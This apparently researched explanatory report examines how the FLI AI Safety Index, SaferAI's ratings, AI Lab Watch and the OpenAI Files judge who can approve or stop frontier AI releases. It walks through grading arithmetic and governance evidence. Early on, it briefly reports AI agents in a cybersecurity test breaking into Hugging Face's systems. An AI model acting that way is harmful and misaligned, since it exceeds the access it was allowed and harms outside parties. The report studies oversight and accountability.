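# How scorecards and trackers judge who holds decision authority at frontier AI developers

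## Decision authority at AI developers and the public evidence about it

Decision authority at an AI developer is the power to approve, delay, reverse or stop the training, internal use or release of an AI model. It matters most at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some of their models can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, so releasing one, or even letting staff use it, can affect people outside the company. The companies mostly make these decisions themselves.

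Outsiders do not attend AI companies' internal meetings, so several groups use the public record to publish judgments of how the companies govern themselves. Three scorecards give each company a grade or a number: the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the ratings from the nonprofit SaferAI, and AI Lab Watch, which is the work of one researcher. The OpenAI Files organises evidence about a single company and gives no score.

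### One model on its way to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, after an unusually public month of testing and delay. The company judges its models against its Preparedness Framework. This is a safety framework, a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold in a dangerous field needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development.

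OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could no longer rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, from tests run over the preceding few days. It paused internal work with its model Astra where that work did not yet meet stricter security controls. Earlier that summer, OpenAI had halted certain training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, after AI agents running a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, reports that a large training run restarted on 28 August, that the company now believed Astra met the Critical threshold, and that it judged the new safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released Astra two days later, at first limiting its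 most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers.

At each of these steps, someone could have decided differently. Someone can halt a training run or hold a model back before staff use it widely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that can block internal use, and monitoring that alerts people who can stop a task under way. Someone must also decide whether test results amount to "High" or "Critical", and this technical-sounding judgment determines which duties apply.

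The developer then makes the go/no-go decision on whether the model may proceed to its next stage. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. OpenAI says the group may recommend approving deployment, or ask for more evaluation or stronger protections.

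A government can override a developer's decision to release a model. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after the model's public release, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

Some people in a company are responsible for questioning management's decisions about risk but not for making them. Risk managers call this a challenge function. At Anthropic, for example, an internal Stress-Testing Team could read the passages that the company had redacted from a public risk report, and the company asked the team whether the redactions were appropriate.

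The two OpenAI announcements use "we" throughout and do not name the person or body that ordered the August pause or found the safeguards sufficient. Readers can see what the company did and can look up who should have decided in the Preparedness Framework, but they can only guess whether the designated decision-makers made those decisions.

### Formal and effective authority

Formal authority is the power a document grants, while effective authority is what a person or body can bring about when a decision comes up. Power can also be advisory or binding. Executives may reject an advisory body's recommendation, but a body with binding power can delay a launch against their wishes. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is advisory on paper.

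The two distinctions only partly correspond. An advisory group may in practice decide if executives have never rejected its recommendations, while a board committee with a binding veto may have little effect if it learns of a launch only the evening before. Documents are fairly good evidence of who holds formal authority, but they provide very little evidence of who decides in practice.

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 shows how much decision authority can differ from the public evidence about it. Under the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, a named Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination of how a new model changes the company's published risk analysis. The model's system card describes that procedure and two decisions of a different kind. Before allowing widespread internal use, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of the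 model's alignment, something it had never done before. After tests showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems on its own, the company gave it only to a small number of partners. Anthropic states in a footnote that the decision against general release did not stem from the policy's requirements.

Anthropic's most consequential decision about the model was a restriction that its policy, the document outsiders grade, did not require. The company's extra caution can be reassuring, but no rule keeps the restriction in place. Someone who had studied the policy closely would have known who signs off on the risk analysis but could not have predicted the outcome.

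### What outsiders can read

Safety frameworks are the most convenient evidence, because they are public, fairly short and written for the purpose. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its own *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists twelve companies with such a policy. A framework can show which body reviews a model, who makes the final decision and what is supposed to trigger a pause, but not whether the company follows it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025), gives the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Relying on frameworks can also make a company with careful habits and a thin document look worse than it is.

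Frameworks are also starting to carry legal weight. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains unclear. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how its practices fit both regimes. Legal force makes a firm promise more believable, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to avoid firm promises by writing "may" instead of "will".

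Corporate charters and filings show who owns a company, who appoints its directors, and to whom the directors owe their duties. These powers are more distant from decisions about individual models, which charters seldom address. Fortune (2026) reported that after OpenAI's restructuring, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the OpenAI Group and Microsoft held 27%. Such facts are hard to misrepresent, but they need careful reading, because a charter can give a small shareholder the right to appoint directors, and because the power to replace a chief executive is poorly suited to stopping a single launch.

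System cards, also called model cards, are the reports that companies publish when they release a model. They come closest to a record of what happened. The dates and pauses in the accounts of Astra and Mythos Preview come mostly from these cards and the announcements around them. But the company chooses what to include, and outsiders often cannot check it. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, could not verify that the final safeguards worked. That left the public with what Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) called "OpenAI's word". Companies also revise the cards. The Astra card's change log has entries for three separate days in its first month.

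A model report is more useful alongside a framework, because outsiders can then compare what a developer did with what it promised. For example, the forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* compares the dates of the Mythos Preview launch with Anthropic's own rule on when a much more capable model requires a published discussion of its risks. It argues that the company did not follow that rule.

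Questionnaires can gather information that no company has published. For the 2026 index, Future of Life Institute staff sent nine companies 35 questions, including 16 about whistleblowing policies and only three about the internal use of models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. The institute cannot verify the replies and has to assume that official statements are truthful, which it acknowledges is a significant limitation.

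Press reports can reveal what a company would rather not announce, as well as changes that leave its framework untouched. In August 2026, between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the model's release, a report circulated that the company had dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and given the work to other groups. The summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) is machine-written and brief, so it is weak evidence about who took over which duty. Still, OpenAI went on citing the Preparedness Framework in September, and nobody reading that document alone would have suspected a reorganisation. Press coverage is uneven, however. Reporters pursue some companies much harder than others, and a lack of critical reports may reflect good conduct or merely a lack of sources.

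Former employees are the only people who have seen decisions being made inside a company and may be willing to describe them. They speak from memory about the period before they left, and those who speak are more likely to be unhappy than those who don't. Companies can also discourage them from speaking. *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), published by The Tech Oversight Project at the launch of the OpenAI Files, cited testimony from dozens of former staff. Some of it concerned restrictive non-disclosure agreements and threats to equity that employees had already earned. Where such agreements exist, a lack of complaints is weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

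### How a sentence becomes a score

Scorecards compare companies by coding the evidence, which means assigning a category, score or grade to a passage or reported fact under a stated rule. Each item a scorecard judges is a criterion (FLI calls it an indicator), and a criterion's weight is its share of the total score.

Suppose a company's framework includes this sentence: "Before release, the Safety Committee will review all test results and may advise the chief executive to delay." Coders for two scorecards could both read it correctly and still give the company opposite scores, because their criteria differ. If the criterion is whether the framework names a body that reviews models before release, the company would get 100%. If the criterion is whether anyone other than the chief executive can stop a release, it would get 0%, because the committee can only advise.

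The effect on the company's total depends on the criterion's weight. If the company averages 40% on everything else and the criterion counts for a tenth of the total, the company ends with 46% under the first rule (0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 100) and 36% under the second. If the criterion counts for three tenths, the totals are 58% and 28%. A competitor that writes that its committee "must approve" every release would get full marks under both rules, so a scorecard using only the question about review gives the same mark to a committee that advises and one that can block a release.

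Scorecards handle these choices differently. Stelling and colleagues score "we may consider" lower than "we will" because they hold that a framework should commit a company to a course of action before the danger arises. FLI sets no weights within a subject area and lets its expert graders decide how much each factor counts.

### From the 2023 summit to the editions of 2026

The first comparison of this kind came out of the AI Safety Summit that the British government hosted in November 2023. On 27 October the government published a list of 42 recommended practices for frontier developers, and six companies released their safety policies at its request. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the policies with the list in a rapid review published by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The team of fifteen gave a company two points for each practice it met, one for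 each it maybe met and none for each it failed to meet, and at least two people checked each score. All practices had equal weight, and the maximum was 84 points. Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI lost most of their points because none of them had yet published a policy on scaling up capabilities responsibly, now known as a safety framework. Microsoft had referred to OpenAI's policy, which was unfinished. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish such frameworks, and later scorecards could draw on much more published material.

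Zach Stein-Perlman, who co-wrote the 2023 review, launched AI Lab Watch on 30 April 2024. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) describes the project as unfunded and "just me". SaferAI ran its first ratings in October 2024, Semafor reported, and the Future of Life Institute lists November 2024 for its first index. Stein-Perlman rebuilt AI Lab Watch from scratch in May 2025, but had mixed feelings about its scores and preferred to see it mostly as "a collection of information" (Stein-Perlman, 2025, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*). Three weeks later, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, two watchdog groups that Fortune (2025) described as nonprofits, published the OpenAI Files.

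| Tracker | Who runs it | First published | Latest edition | What it reads | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit | November 2024 | July 2026 | Public documents, test results, press reports, a company survey | Letter grades from an expert panel |
| SaferAI's ratings | SaferAI, a nonprofit | October 2024 | July 2026 | Published safety frameworks | Percentages |
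| AI Lab Watch | Zach Stein-Perlman | April 2024 | September 2025 | Public information on what companies do and promise | Percentages |
| The OpenAI Files | The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project | June 2025 | Not issued in editions | Over 200 sources, including accounts by former staff | Documented concerns, no score |

Scores from different years and trackers can't be compared directly. Anthropic led in 2023 with 82% and again in SaferAI's 2025 study with 34%, but the two studies used different standards and scales. The 2023 team measured it against a government's list of good practice, using three possible marks, while SaferAI measured it against risk management practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, on a much finer scale. The lower score therefore doesn't show that Anthropic became less safe. Scores also depend on when a tracker stops collecting evidence.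 FLI closed its evidence for the 2026 index on 3 June, two months before OpenAI first warned that Astra might be Critical, so the index's grades for OpenAI are based on how the company handled earlier models.

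## The FLI AI Safety Index: expert grades based on evidence sheets

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades AI companies from A+ to F. The July 2026 edition is the fourth, and the institute's home page still listed it as the latest on 2 December 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta a D+, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) gave the ranking and reported that the largest companies had weakened key commitments. The evidence on who can approve or stop a model is further down in the index, in about 85 pages of tables that the institute calls grading sheets.

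### From evidence to grade

FLI's staff choose the index's indicators. The 2026 edition has 37, grouped into six domains. Thirty-five carried over from the previous edition, and the two new ones, on serious incidents and on military use, are both in the Current Harms domain.

| Domain | What it covers | Indicators | Share of the total per indicator, if all in a domain counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
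| Risk Assessment | Tests for dangerous capabilities, by the company and by outsiders | 6 | 2.8% |
| Current Harms | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | 9 | 1.9% |
| Safety Frameworks | Published policies on severe risks | 4 | 4.2% |
| Existential Safety | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | 4 | 4.2% |
| Governance and Accountability | Legal structure and whistleblowing | 4 | 4.2% |
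| Information Sharing | Openness, voluntary commitments, positions on regulation | 10 | 1.7% |

The staff chose the nine companies mainly by their models' rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard, on 11 April 2026, and made sure that North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten that day, but FLI kept it for one more edition.

They then gathered evidence up to 3 June. They preferred companies' own documents to press reports, which they used for practices that companies had not disclosed. The survey they emailed to companies on 20 April filled some of the remaining gaps. Each indicator on the finished sheets has a definition, a reason for including it and a short entry on each company, usually with links. The staff also summarise Chinese regulation and quote the matching duties from the EU's Code of Practice and from laws in California, New York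 and Illinois. This is background for the reviewers, and meeting a legal duty doesn't earn a company any particular grade.

The Future of Life Institute sent the full set of sheets to seven reviewers on the day it stopped collecting evidence. Five are academics who work on AI: Stuart Russell of Berkeley, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal, Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Yi Zeng of Renmin University of China. Robert Trager directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth-led group that advocates AI regulation. The reviewers graded only the domains close to their expertise. A reviewer gives each company one letter grade for a whole domain and can add comments, which FLI quotes without naming the reviewer.

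FLI gives reviewers a short description of each letter grade to keep their grading consistent. In Governance and Accountability, an A requires "clear, enforceable accountability across all levels". A B allows minor gaps, a C means basic mechanisms with limited clarity, a D means vague roles and few channels for reporting, and an F means that governance is "absent or nominal". These standards are absolute, so all nine companies could get the same grade. None of the descriptions mentions the power to stop a model, although a reviewer could read it into "enforceable".

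Reviewers choose their own weights within a domain, so when grading governance, one may give the most weight to a company's legal structure and another to how it treats employees who speak up. FLI concedes that this freedom is in tension with consistency between reviewers.

FLI converts each reviewer's letter grade to a number on the US grade-point scale (A is 4.0, B is 3.0, C is 2.0, D is 1.0 and F is 0, and a plus or minus is worth about a third of a point). It averages the reviewers' numbers to get a company's score in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. Anthropic's overall score is 2.66.

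Anyone who tries to rebuild that figure from Anthropic's published domain grades (C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+) will get a lower one:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55

The difference comes from rounding. FLI publishes only letter grades for the domains, and it evidently rounds down. For example, OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 became a C, although a C+ starts at 2.3. A B in governance can therefore stand for any score from 3.0 to just under 3.3.

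Rounding can also make a tiny change look significant. On the Future of Life Institute's scorecards, OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ in December 2025 to C in July 2026, and the July scorecard marks the fall with a downward arrow. The underlying score fell by only 0.03 points, from 2.31 to 2.28, and the text of the July edition still lists 2.28 as a C+.

Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a B came from reviewers who all gave a B or from an even split between A and C. FLI also doesn't publish how many people graded each domain, which matters because the panel is so small. If four reviewers graded governance and all gave Anthropic a B, changing one of those grades to a B- would lower the average to 2.93 and the published grade to a B-. Nobody outside the institute can compute standard measures of agreement between graders for this index. Confidentiality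 may let reviewers grade more freely, especially those whose research depends on access to the companies' models, but FLI could still publish the spread of the grades without names.

In the anonymous comments, reviewers disagreed about the companies with the least evidence. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found "not much to evaluate" in governance, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation against employees.

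### Where the index records who decides

Under Governance and Accountability, the obvious place to look for who holds decision authority, only one of the four indicators deals with control of the company. That indicator, Company Structure and Mandate, covers legally binding arrangements that help a company put safety ahead of short-term profit, such as a cap on investors' returns or a charter as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The other three cover how openly a company publishes its whistleblowing policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated whistleblowers.

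FLI puts the go/no-go decision in a different domain, Safety Frameworks, under an indicator called Risk Governance. The indicator has six parts: decision making, advice and challenge, audit, oversight, culture, and transparency. The entries summarise each company's published framework on these points, mostly with page references.

Under this arrangement, OpenAI's chain of command is split across three entries. Under Safety Frameworks, the decision-making entry covers the Safety Advisory Group and the leaders who can overrule it, and the oversight entry covers the board's Safety and Security Committee, which may reverse a decision. The structure entry, under Governance and Accountability, shows that this committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and not to the company that builds the models. On paper, then, OpenAI's C for Governance and Accountability reflects its legal structure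 and its treatment of whistleblowers, while its executives' power to overrule their safety advisers counts toward its C+ for Safety Frameworks.

A rough calculation shows how much this evidence can affect the overall score. Each domain makes up a sixth of that score, and both of the relevant domains have four indicators. If indicators counted equally within a domain, Company Structure and Risk Governance would each contribute 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/24 of the total. Together they would contribute 2/24, or about 8%, compared with 3/24, or 12.5%, for whistleblowing. A company that raised its Risk Governance grade from an F to an A would gain 4.0/24, or 0.17 points, about half the distance from one overall grade to the next.

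The 8% is only an illustration, since reviewers choose their own weights and may have based the governance grade mostly on legal structure. It overstates the share in one respect, because two of the six parts of Risk Governance, culture and transparency, have little to do with who can stop a launch. But it also leaves out facts about authority that FLI filed elsewhere. For example, under Anthropic's framework, certain risk decisions require joint approval by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body without a financial stake in the company. FLI lists this rule under Risk Treatment as well as Risk Governance.

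A single grade for a whole domain can also hide a change in authority. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development unilaterally, and now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C+ in December to B- in July. Reviewers praised the framework for its detail, its accountable officer and its provisions for outside review, and these strengths apparently outweighed the lost commitment. Someone who followed only the grades could easily conclude that Anthropic had accepted tighter limits on its own decisions, although it had given itself more discretion over whether to pause.

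The entries on company structure vary widely in detail. OpenAI's runs to several paragraphs and covers its October 2025 restructuring and the disputes that led up to it. For Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, the whole entry reads "For-profit company", and Google DeepMind's adds only that it is part of Google. This is partly because FLI defines the indicator as covering legal commitments that restrain managers or shareholders, and a company without any has nothing to list.

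But ordinary companies also have people who appoint the directors and control the votes, and a reviewer can't tell from these entries whether a company's founder controls it or its shares are spread among thousands of small shareholders. Nor can a reviewer tell from "part of Google" whether Google DeepMind or its parent makes the final decision on a release.

### Scoring the whistleblowing policies

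The most exact-looking numbers in the governance domain rate the quality of whistleblowing policies, and they come from FLI's own staff, not the panel. The staff score each policy on 29 items, from 0 to 10, and the panel sees the results on the evidence sheets. The items are drawn from international standards, including the EU's whistleblowing directive, with some additions specific to AI. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people in the industry who want to flag risks, helped with the research.

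| Group of items | Number of items | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who may use them | 8 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection against retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation of reports | 5 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Running and checking the system | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI safety | 4 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| **Overall** | **29** | **5.7** | **5.6** | **5.4** | **4.7** | **1.0** |

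Alibaba Cloud and Mistral scored 0.5 each, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0.

The overall score is the average of the five group scores, so an item in a smaller group counts for more. Each of the four AI items counts for 5% of the total, twice as much as an item on reporting channels. Anthropic's lead depends on this weighting. If all 29 items count equally, Google has 171 points out of 290, Anthropic 170 and OpenAI 169.

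Google's scores also contain a mistake. The table gives Google full marks on all four AI items but only a 9 for the group, so either the group score or one of the item scores is wrong. If the group score were 10, Google's overall score would be 5.8 and it would come first. The totals for xAI and Mistral don't match their item scores either. The safest reading is that the three leading policies are about equally good and Meta's is somewhat weaker.

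The staff gave a 0 where they found no information. This rewards companies for publishing, but a company with a good private policy can get the same score as a company with no policy. Z.ai, for instance, skipped the whistleblowing part of the survey. FLI acknowledges that, in general, poor transparency and poor practice are hard to tell apart.

The zeros are ambiguous even for companies that disclosed a lot. California's SB 53 requires an internal channel through which employees can anonymously report a catastrophic risk and receive monthly updates. Yet OpenAI, Google and Meta all scored 0 on the item for fully anonymous reporting with secure two-way communication. They may lack such a system or may have one they didn't describe.

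The scores also rest on different kinds of evidence. Anthropic's 5.7 and OpenAI's 5.4 are based on public policies. Google has a public code of conduct with some reporting channels but no public whistleblowing policy, and its 5.6 is based on what it told FLI in the survey. Outsiders can therefore hold OpenAI to the wording of its policy, but they have to trust Google's survey answers, which FLI could not verify. The 1.0 for xAI comes from its answers to the previous survey.

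Whistleblowing policies affect decision authority indirectly. They don't give anyone the power to stop a launch, but employees may be the only people who know that management has bypassed the company's own safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all got full marks for protecting employees who report violations of a safety framework.

Results are more mixed on whether companies have a separate channel for reports about senior executives or directors. OpenAI and Google scored 10, and Anthropic scored 0. But the Risk Governance sheet records that reports about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, whom it calls "the dedicated executive risk role", can go to a member of the board. The two entries contradict each other unless FLI doesn't regard the officer as a senior executive.

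Reviewers' grades did not closely follow the policy scores. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have policy scores within 0.3 points of one another, but their governance grades are B, C- and C respectively. Some of the gap must come from legal structure and some from the companies' record of dealing with dissent. FLI otherwise avoids suggesting weights, but it suggests that evidence about that record from the past two years should count twice as much as older evidence.

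Meta had the most damaging record. An arbitration ruling that Meta had sought bars a former director from promoting her critical memoir, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. OpenAI's entry includes the January 2026 dismissal of an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature. The company gave sexual discrimination as the reason for the dismissal. FLI knew of no reported cases of retaliation at Anthropic. In Google's entry, an engineer claims that the company dismissed him for protesting against its military work, which Google denies. The entry also includes a case that began with a sales employee's complaint about a manager's behaviour toward clients. A judge rejected all her claims. The sales case has no visible connection with AI safety, and even the engineer's case provides little evidence about who approves a model.

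A reviewer's private weights can change the grade of a company with a mixed record like Meta's. In an invented example, a company deserves a D for structure, a C for publishing its whistleblowing policy, a B for the policy's quality and an F for its treatment of dissenters. With equal weights, it averages 1.5, a D+. A reviewer who gives half the weight to the treatment of dissenters gets 1.0, a D, and one who gives half to the policy's quality gets 2.0, a C.

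### Governance grades from 2025 to 2026

Seven experts graded six companies in the first edition, published in late 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's list of past editions. The table shows the grades for Governance and Accountability in the three editions since then.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A- | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C- | C+ | C |
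| Google DeepMind | D | C- | C- |
| Meta | D- | D | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | D+ | D- |
| xAI | C- | D | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D+ | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D+ | D | F |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | F |

Anthropic's grades are the most puzzling. They fell from A- to B- in five months and then recovered to B. Because grades are rounded, the drop could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3 points, and the recovery from almost nothing to 0.6. Yet in 2026 FLI marked its entry on Anthropic's structure "Same as AI Safety Index Summer 2025". The entry describes a public benefit corporation and a trust that can select and remove a growing share of the board. In December, FLI listed areas where Anthropic had deteriorated, but none concerned governance. It cited the lack of a trial of how much Anthropic's models help people do harm and a new default of training on users' conversations.

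The most likely reason for the drop in Anthropic's governance grade is that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) changed what the domain covered. In the July 2025 index, Governance and Accountability had a fifth indicator, on lobbying about AI safety rules. By December, FLI had moved policy engagement to another domain, Information Sharing. Anthropic had supported AI safety rules more than other American companies, so its governance grade no longer benefited from that record. FLI was urging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to lobby less against state laws, so the move helped their governance grades, which went up.

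The pattern fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because other things happened in the same months. OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which reviewers considered better than a purely for-profit company. Google DeepMind told FLI more about its whistleblowing policy.

The panel also changed, from six graders in July 2025 to eight in December and seven in July 2026. Only four people served all three times. Jessica Newman, who founded and directs an AI security initiative at Berkeley, was on both 2025 panels but not the 2026 one, which Trager joined. FLI describes the panel's composition in 2026 as largely unchanged. But each domain has only a few graders, so one new member can change a grade.

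Anthropic's small recovery is easier to explain, since by early 2026 the company had published the whistleblowing policy it was promising in December. But publication can't explain the earlier drop, because the policy was also unpublished in July 2025, when Anthropic got its A-.

Reviewers may have become stricter. DeepSeek's grade fell from D+ to F in a year, although its 2026 entries contain almost nothing beyond its for-profit status, the lack of a public whistleblowing policy and the lack of reported incidents. It is hard to see how DeepSeek could have made its governance worse in that year. Fewer reviewers probably gave companies the benefit of the doubt in 2026 than in 2025 where there was no evidence.

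xAI's grades are easier to connect with events. In May 2024, the company quietly gave up its status as a benefit corporation, a legal form with a stated public purpose, and it still claimed the status in court a year later. The change became public in August 2025, between two editions of the index, and the governance grade fell from C- to D. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and the next grade was an F.

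A change in a company's governance grade is therefore weak evidence that decision authority inside the company has changed. Comparing the evidence sheet entries between editions is more informative, because it at least shows whether FLI found new facts.

### A campaigning organisation as examiner

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) takes sides in the debate about AI. Its home page carries the slogan "Fighting for a human future", invites visitors to take action and describes its policy advocacy in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere. A company with a bad grade can object that a campaign group designed the index.

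Two of the ten indicators in Information Sharing strengthen the objection. One gives credit for answering FLI's own survey, and the other for endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A company could have very careful launch procedures and still think such a ban is a bad idea, and it is hard to see why that opinion should lower its grade for sharing information.

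These two indicators have little direct effect on the overall grade, however. If all indicators are weighted equally, each makes up 1/60 of the total, so a company with an A on both would be only 0.13 points ahead of one with an F on both. Z.ai's chief executive signed the statement and no leader of the other eight companies did, yet Z.ai got a D for Information Sharing, the same as Alibaba Cloud and xAI. The survey affects grades more through the evidence it collects, because a company that won't cooperate with FLI gets a zero for every unpublished part of its whistleblowing policy.

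The choice of domains matters more. FLI made Existential Safety a sixth of the total, while acknowledging that the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly cover a company's strategy for existential risk. No company got more than a D+ in that domain. Without it, Anthropic's overall score would be about 2.9, a B-, and OpenAI's would be a little above 2.4, a C+. Including it makes the industry look worse but doesn't change the order of the top three companies.

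In reply, FLI points to its panel. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, FLI's announcement of the December edition, Cumming (2025) attributes the evaluation to "an independent panel of leading experts". FLI chose the members for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and it leaves the domain grades to them. Its staff applied the same search rules to every company, and they publish the evidence sheets so that companies can point out errors. These are real safeguards against staff marking down a company because they dislike it.

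They do less to guard against a shared outlook. FLI picks the indicators, writes the entries, scores the whistleblowing policies and selects the panel, and some panelists are also campaigners. Revanur leads an advocacy group, and Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk. In a comment FLI published with the July 2026 edition, Krueger called the companies' lack of progress toward credible safety plans "scandalous". A panel can be independent of the companies, and even of FLI's management, and still consist largely of people who were already worried. FLI admits that the panelists' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgments.

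On decision authority, the objection affects the grades much more than it affects the evidence. The entries on who approves a release mostly quote or paraphrase the companies' own frameworks, so readers can check them whatever they think of FLI. Someone who distrusts FLI's opinion of OpenAI can still use the evidence sheet to find the relevant page of the Preparedness Framework.

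## SaferAI's ratings: 65 weighted criteria applied to published frameworks

SaferAI, a French risk-management nonprofit, grades many of the same safety frameworks that FLI's reviewers read, but it publishes the score and weight of every criterion. Anyone can therefore recalculate a company's total and see how much a particular promise adds to it, which nobody outside FLI can do with FLI's index.

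The forum post *Towards quantitative AI risk management* describes an early version of SaferAI's ratings, which scored companies out of 5. A score above 4 counted as strong risk management, and no company came close. By July 2025 SaferAI was using percentages and 65 criteria. The fullest account is the study by Stelling and colleagues, first posted in December 2025 and revised in March 2026, which covers twelve companies.

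### A benchmark from nuclear power, aviation and finance

The criteria come from a proposal that Siméon Campos, Henry Papadatos and colleagues published in 2025. They took practices that are routine in nuclear power, aviation and finance and adapted them to advanced AI. Stelling and colleagues turned the proposal into 65 criteria in four groups, each worth a quarter of the total:

- **Risk identification:** whether the company covers the known dangers, looks for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm.
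- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk it will accept, and how it would notice that a model exceeds that limit.
- **Risk treatment:** its safeguards, and how it checks that they still work.
- **Risk governance:** who makes the decisions and who checks them.

The proposal centres on an if-then rule. A company sets a risk tolerance, ideally in numbers, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. It then chooses a key risk indicator, a measurable stand-in for the danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test, and a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work, such as the share of harmful requests the model refuses. If the hacking score passes a set level, the refusal rate must reach a set level too. If the company can't reach that refusal rate, it stops development or release until it can.

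A company that followed this rule strictly would leave its executives little to decide just before a launch. Most of the power would lie with whoever set the thresholds and whoever interpreted the tests. No company is close to that point. All twelve score below 25% for defining how much risk they will accept, and none states a tolerance that combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood. The judgment of the people in charge therefore matters much more than it would if companies met the benchmark.

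Stelling and colleagues call the benchmark aspirational and say that low scores are to be expected in such a young field. They also argue that AI companies can't learn from a long series of accidents, as older industries did, because some of the harms could be irreversible. That is a good reason to ask for plans in advance, but it doesn't determine how much each part of a plan should count. The criteria draw on practices that have been used for decades, but SaferAI translated those practices into AI criteria and set the weights according to its own view of what matters. Three of the study's six authors had also worked on the 2025 proposal.

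### Why SaferAI stopped reading everything else

For its first ratings, in October 2024, SaferAI read all the public documents it could find, including system cards and research papers. It now reads only the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues regard a framework as a formal and continuing commitment, whereas a system card or paper may describe something the company did once. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model without a fixed list of dangers. If its current framework doesn't mention the practice, a rater can't tell whether the company still does it.

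The narrower scope is also fairer to small companies, which would otherwise lose marks for publishing less. And system cards vary so much in depth, even between models from the same company, that SaferAI doubted it could score them consistently.

Scoring only published frameworks makes the scores easier to compare but excludes the best evidence of what companies do. OpenAI's pause on some work with Astra in August 2026 and Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview appear in announcements and system cards, so neither would earn the company credit under the current rules.

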